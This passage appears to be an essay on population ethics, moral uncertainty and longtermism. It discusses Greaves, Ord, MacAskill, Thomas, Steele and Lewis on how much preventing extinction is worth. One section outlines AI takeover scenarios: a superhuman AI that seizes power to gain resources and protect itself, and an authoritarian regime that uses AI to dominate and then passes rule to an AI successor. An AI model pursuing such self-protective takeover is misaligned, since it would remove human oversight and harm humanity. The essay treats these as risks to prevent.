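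Greaves and Ord reply that preventing extinction is more like buying home insurance, which is sensible even if the chance of making a claim is well under 1%. They think totalism is a serious theory that an honest inquirer should give at least about 1% credence, and that its advice to prevent extinction is hardly repugnant. That seems right about totalism, but the insurance analogy is less convincing once we include the chance of success. The measure in the illustration had a one in a hundred million chance of preventing extinction. With 1% credence in totalism, the chance that the measure prevents extinction and that totalism is true is one in ten billion. The corresponding figure in Greaves and Ord's example is one in ten million. Greaves said in 2020 that fanaticism was a largely open question, and that ordinary arguments for reducing extinction risk already face it.

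The method also leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. Given any credence in totalism or critical-level theories, a large enough population with lives just above the averaged critical level has a higher expected value than any smaller population with wonderful lives. Greaves and Ord concede that this looks more like Pascal's Mugging, and that it would not be unreasonable to reject the whole method because of their results.

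Simple repairs have problems too. Greaves pointed out in the interview that ignoring every possibility below some tiny probability doesn't work, because we can divide the possibilities so finely that all of them fall below it. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers putting a ceiling on how much value can count. Suppose you have 49% credence in a theory on which one option is worth 100,000, and 51% in a theory on which the other is worth 10,000. Intuitively, you should choose the first. But a ceiling of 100 reduces both values to 100, so the second option has the higher expected value, 51 to 49.

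Baker also notes that for any moral theory there is another that is identical except that it makes the stakes, say, a million times higher. Greaves and Ord would give such "hysterical" theories very low credence. Baker replies that the two versions are equally simple and explain the same things, so only raw intuition can favour one. This matters for extinction because the exaggerated version could just as well be person-affecting. In the illustration, moving 0.1% of your credence from the neutral view to a version with a million times the stakes would make each present life worth about 1,000, and the reduction in extinction risk would again equal only about ten present lives. An exaggerated totalism could raise that number again, so without some limit on such theories the method gives no stable answer.

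### Favourite theories and bargaining

A simpler rule, "my favourite theory", is to follow whichever theory you find most likely. Someone with 99% credence in the neutral view would give no weight to future lives. But the rule ignores the stakes. It can also make the priority of preventing extinction depend on how we count theories, which shouldn't matter. Suppose you have 40% credence in totalism and 20% in each of three person-affecting theories. Totalism is your favourite if we count the other three separately, but not if we count them as one.

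In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine theories as people negotiating over what you should do. They use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool in economics. For each option, they measure how much each theory gains compared with a "disagreement point", the outcome if the negotiation fails. They then raise each gain to the power of your credence in that theory and multiply the results. The best option is the one with the highest product.

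Suppose you are dividing a budget between extinction risk and saving present lives, and every dollar does equally much good. Totalism favours spending it all on extinction risk and the neutral view favours spending nothing on it. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst result, and you spend a share *x* on extinction risk, the product is proportional to

*x*^0.01 × (1 − *x*)^0.99,

which is highest at *x* = 0.01. Extinction risk gets 1% of the money, however many future lives are at stake. Maximising expected moral value would give it everything or nothing, depending on which use of the money has the higher expected value.

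Many people like to split their donations in this way, but the method has less appealing implications. It is indifferent between splitting the budget and holding a lottery with a 1% chance that the whole budget goes to reducing extinction risk. The verdict can also change when we combine unrelated decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk, and also whether to kill one person to save two. Under this method, if she takes the decisions separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should give the money to reducing extinction risk and refuse to kill, because this follows each theory on the issue that is more important under that theory.

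Bargaining does not fully prevent fanaticism either. If the disagreement point is terrible on the neutral view but matters little on totalism, the whole budget can go to what totalism recommends, even with only 1% credence in totalism. The 2019 draft tentatively favours some version of maximising expected value over bargaining, while the abstract of the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

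Greaves still preferred maximising expected value in 2020. She suggested that busy people look for options that are good according to many moral theories. But she added that it can be right to gamble on an option even with only 30% credence that it is best, if it would be vastly better than the alternatives in that case and only slightly worse otherwise.

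## Whether longtermism depends on extinction being bad

Because population ethics is so uncertain, it would help to find a way of benefiting the far future that most theories favour. Greaves and MacAskill think there is one. Their 2021 paper, also a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad), defends axiological strong longtermism. According to this thesis, in today's most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which starts about a century from now. Any such option also does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

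One natural doubt about longtermism is that the effects of our actions fade, leaving nothing predictable after a few centuries. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for some decisions, but make an exception for those that affect which "persistent state" the world enters. A persistent state is one that the world, once in it, can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. If the world may soon settle into either of two such states, one better than the other, an action that changes the odds between them has expected effects that last as long as the states do.

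Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. The alternative, humanity's continued existence, doesn't quite fit the pattern, because the world is already in that state. But the argument only requires that the world could leave that state and that our actions now affect the chance that it does.

### What $100 could do

Greaves and MacAskill compare several uses of money with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For pandemics, they start from a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the next century, and assume that $250 billion spent on healthcare systems would reduce that risk by a hundredth. Each $100 then lowers the chance of extinction by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, which is well below the 1–10% that experts tended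 to give. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred of these catastrophes, so each $100 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹². Multiplying by the expected number of future lives gives the equivalent number of lives saved per $100:

| Use of $100 (2021 inputs) | Main estimate (10²⁴ lives) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
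| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, pandemic preparedness does slightly worse than bednets, and only AI safety does better, by a factor of 4,000. But the AI inputs are the least certain, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for them. If the risk from AI were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate, less than bednets would save. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination of numbers unreasonable, but admit that the question is contentious.

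The inputs also date from 2021, when Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk and spent less than $30 million a year on it. AI and AI safety work have changed a great deal since then, so the table shows the argument as it stood in 2021, not what $100 would achieve in 2026.

The asteroid and pandemic figures depend on the totalist assumption that every missing life is a loss. Greaves and MacAskill concede that on a person-affecting approach extinction is "in itself at worst neutral". Preventing it may therefore be better than the best near-term options "only conditional on controversial population axiologies". Someone who holds the dismissive view has no reason to accept the figures in those two rows.

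### Improving a future that happens anyway

AI might be different, because an AI catastrophe need not leave the future empty. Greaves and MacAskill describe two such catastrophes. In the first, an AI system far more capable than humans takes over to gain resources and protect itself, and eliminates or permanently suppresses humanity. In the second, an authoritarian country is the first to build such a system and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers make revolt impossible, and the leader eventually hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. An AI ruler doesn't age and can copy itself, so either regime could last as long as civilisation does.

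A ruler with almost any ambitious goal could use resources and workers, so the population could be very large in both cases. Preventing the catastrophe would then improve future lives without increasing their number. This would be worth doing even if the future were bad on the whole, because it would make that future less bad.

Suppose the future would contain either 1,000 people living in freedom at a welfare level of 80 or 1,000 people living under the regime at 20. If they were the same people, almost everyone would agree that freedom is better. But a change this large affects who is conceived, so after a few generations the two futures would contain different people. Wide person-affecting views can still pair them off and count a loss of 60 for each pair, as totalism does. Narrow views cannot, because nobody exists in both futures. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this makes narrow views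 implausible.

That reply is fair to the most extreme narrow views, which can't rank heaven above hell if the inhabitants differ, but other narrow views are less vulnerable to it. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) considers a choice between creating people with slightly bad lives and creating different people with good lives, where the second option leaves the present generation somewhat worse off. The people with bad lives would have a complaint about having been created, and many different views can let those complaints outweigh the present generation's loss. So if lives under the regime were at −20, many narrow views would favour preventing it, whereas if they were at 20, a narrow view would find nothing wrong with the regime except its effects on people who exist either way.

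Someone can agree that the free future is better but deny that we have to bring it about. Southan's *Summary*, a short guide to Mogensen's paper *Staking our future*, illustrates this with an imaginary woman called Hiroko. She is permitted to have a mildly happy child rather than none, and to have no child rather than a gloriously happy one. So it is hard to see why she would not be permitted to have the mildly happy child when all three options are open. On Mogensen's view, the happier life can *justify* a sacrifice without *requiring* one, and the same goes for a happier future. A wide theorist will answer that the third option does change what Hiroko is permitted to do. The argument is about making good lives even better, so it doesn't excuse us from preventing miserable ones.

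Rejecting the AI route altogether has drawbacks too. *How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson 2023) proves a series of results about them, one of which needs only three people in each outcome. Suppose a present person has welfare 10 and two future people have 5 each. In the alternative, the present person has 5 and two different future people have 10 and 8. If it makes no difference which people have which levels, the first outcome is exactly as good as one where the present person has 5 and the two new people have 10 and 5. Raising the last of these from 5 to 8 helps someone and hurts nobody. So the alternative must be better than the first outcome, although it is worse for the only person who exists in both. A narrow theorist can avoid this conclusion by insisting that it does matter who the people are, and someone who already believed that won't see this as much of a drawback.

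### Does the population stay the same size?

Greaves and MacAskill describe the future population in these scenarios as "roughly fixed-size". Its size couldn't be exactly fixed because, as Wilkinson notes, people who live different lives also make different choices about how many children to have. For a totalist, a small difference in numbers hardly matters, but on Bader's view any difference makes two futures incomparable, so the AI route fails.

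The same problem can arise for anyone who thinks that adding a happy person leaves an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, shows this with an example from Rabinowicz. Two people have welfare 3 each. Raising one of them to 4 and adding a third person at 1 looks like an improvement, since one person gains and the addition is neutral. But three people at 3 would be better still, with more total welfare and more equality. So if the change were an improvement, going from two people at 3 to three people at 3 would be one as well, which contradicts neutrality. The extra life has therefore cancelled a real gain, and it can cancel a loss too. If one of two people drops from 4 to 3 while the other stays at 3, the outcome is no worse provided that we also add a third person at 3. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

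How much this weakens the AI route depends on whether adding a person is neutral however good their life is, or only up to some limit. Suppose the free future has 1,010 people at welfare level 80 and the regime has 1,000 at 20, and that we rank populations of the same size by their totals. With no limit, adding ten people at 7,000 to the regime would be neutral. The enlarged regime would then be better than the free future, because it has the same number of people and a higher total (90,000 against 80,800). If the free future were in turn better than the original regime, adding the ten people would be an improvement rather than neutral, so the free future can't be better. With a limit of 100, ten added people could bring the regime's total to at most 21,000, so this argument no longer applies and a theory of this kind can rank the free future higher. The AI route can therefore work with roughly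 equal populations if the limit is moderate, but with no limit it fails if the populations differ by even one person.

Unlimited neutrality has other problems. Steele points out that it makes even world peace incommensurable with human extinction, despite the enormous gain to people already alive. Wilkinson's results for populations of different sizes assume that adding an extremely happy person can't turn an improvement into something that isn't at least as good as the original. Believers in greedy neutrality have to deny this. *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions*, a student's response to Steele's later chapter in the 2025 volume, reports that the chapter's neutrality principle counts a person's absence as no better and no worse than their existing with a good life. In 2022 Steele concluded that neutrality gives critics of longtermism "no easy escape" and that they would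 do better to challenge longtermism's empirical assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that the future population would consist of beings whose lives can go well or badly. Greaves and MacAskill allow that the workforce after a takeover might be almost entirely AIs, and argue that such beings could well have moral status. If the AIs didn't, a takeover that eliminated humanity would leave nobody whose life could be improved, and preventing it would amount to preventing extinction. The assumption matters most on the restricted estimate, which assigns zero credence to computers being conscious. On that estimate, the AI route requires a large human population, which an authoritarian ruler who wanted followers might provide.

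The AI figures in the table also don't apply directly to person-affecting views. They cover every catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, whether it kills everyone or leaves a large population. For a totalist, a future with a large population is that bad only if its lives are on average worth nothing or less. A wide view would count the full loss in those cases, but would not count the missing generations if everyone died. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the 0.1% comes from each kind of catastrophe. If one in ten left a large population, and the spending worked equally well against both kinds, counting only those cases would reduce the figure from 100 lives to 10. Even at one in 4,000, AI safety would do as well as bednets. On a wide view, the original risk estimates therefore matter much more than this discount.

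### The asymmetry under risk

Most person-affecting theories are about how to compare outcomes that are certain, but in practice we can only change probabilities. It isn't easy to extend these theories using expected value theory. The asymmetry suggests that "ought to choose" may not be transitive: we might be required to choose A over B and B over C, but not A over C.

Thomas fills the gap with three principles. First, for each person, only the probability of each pair of results matters, where a pair is what that person gets under one option and what they get under the other. Second, in any given state of the world, only the number of people who get each pair matters, not who they are. Third, copying everyone, so that more people have the same pattern of interests, changes nothing. Thomas proves that these principles determine what a theory implies about risky choices once we know what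 it implies about choices without risk.

The version Thomas works through is "wide", so we should generally improve future lives even when the people differ, and "hard", so we may not create happy people at a cost to those who exist anyway. To compare two options, we add up three things:

- the expected gain or loss to people who exist under both;
- the expected difference in welfare among the others, taking an equal number from each option;
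- the expected welfare of any surplus people, but only if it is negative.

Take the 1,000 future people again. Lowering the chance of the regime by one percentage point raises expected future welfare by

0.01 × (80 − 20) × 1,000 = 600,

so the present generation ought to do it if the cost to them is below 600. Now suppose the danger is extinction. Lowering its chance by one percentage point adds ten people at 80 in expectation. They are surplus people with good lives, so they count for nothing, and the present generation should pay only for its own protection.

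This theory also doesn't favour extinction merely because some future lives would be bad. Thomas allows happy lives to justify creating a few miserable ones, provided that nobody else is made worse off. Because the theory is about what we ought to do, it needn't imply that the happy lives make the world better. That implication was the difficulty for the cancelling idea as an axiology. On "soft" versions, happy lives can also justify making existing people somewhat worse off, so we are permitted but not required to make sacrifices to prevent extinction. Thomas expects a great many views to support making bad future lives fewer and less bad.

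### Counting only the people alive now

Extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and person-affecting views count those deaths. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the cost of preventing them per life-year saved. There were 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so immediate extinction would have taken an average of 32.5 years from each person, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and that spending $1 billion a year would reduce each year's risk by a hundredth. That gives about 247,000 life-years for each $1 billion, or roughly $4,000 per life-year. Using ranges instead of single numbers, Lewis got a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

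That is good value compared with extra healthcare spending in rich countries, but poor value compared with the best global health programmes. Lewis thought extinction prevention was unlikely, though not wildly unlikely, to be the best option on a person-affecting view. The result depends heavily on the inputs. One reader supposed that there was a 10% risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion would cut that risk by a hundredth, to 9.9%. This gives $125 per life saved, far cheaper than bednets. Another reader pointed out that the same precautions would also prevent much more likely disasters that fall short of extinction.

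We can apply the same method to Greaves and MacAskill's figures. Suppose every AI catastrophe they count would kill all eight billion people now alive. Spending $1 billion to reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points would then save 80,000 present lives in expectation, or 0.008 per $100, about a third of the bednet figure. If the risk is 5%, the median in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the same spending would save 0.4 lives per $100, sixteen times the bednet figure. Both estimates are somewhat too high, since many people alive now will die of other causes before the century ends. Their pandemic figures give only about 0.0000015 lives per $100, if we ignore pandemics that kill fewer people.

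So a person-affecting view leaves a real reason to prevent extinction, but whether that reason outweighs the case for bednets depends on how large and how reducible the risk is. For a totalist, counting future lives favors preventing extinction except on the most cautious population estimates or for the smallest reductions in risk. Even then, preventing extinction takes priority only for the next money spent, not for all spending. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument depends crucially on the neglect of these risks, and they aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney draw a similar distinction in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, where they hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. They reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form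 is more plausible.

### Should there be fewer people now?

If a totalist does give extinction risk this priority, it can change their answers to other questions about population. In the second half of the 2016 lecture, Greaves asked whether there should be fewer people in the near term than current trends would produce. Campaigners for a smaller population often argue that fewer people would have more resources each. Greaves replied that this presupposes averagism, since a totalist may prefer more people with slightly less. But a totalist could still favour a smaller population now if a larger one made extinction more likely.

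Greaves thinks it might, because more people speed up science, while institutions mostly need time to develop. In the long run we will probably develop every feasible technology, so speeding one up matters less than whether its safeguards arrive first. Suppose a dangerous technology takes 500 billion person-years to develop, and the institutions to control it take 80 years, whatever the population size. Ten billion people would develop the technology in 50 years, 30 years before the institutions were ready. Five billion would take 100 years, and the institutions would have been ready for 20 years by then.

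To a totalist, having five billion fewer people for a century is a loss of about five billion lives. But with 10¹⁴ lives still to come, reducing extinction risk by 0.005 percentage points would make up for that loss.

Even so, the argument isn't conclusive on its own, because population size also affects how much each person consumes, which could raise or lower the risk. People made poorer by scarce resources may be more likely to go to war over them, while a richer society may be better able to build dangerous technologies. Greaves found the overall effect of these changes in consumption very unclear.
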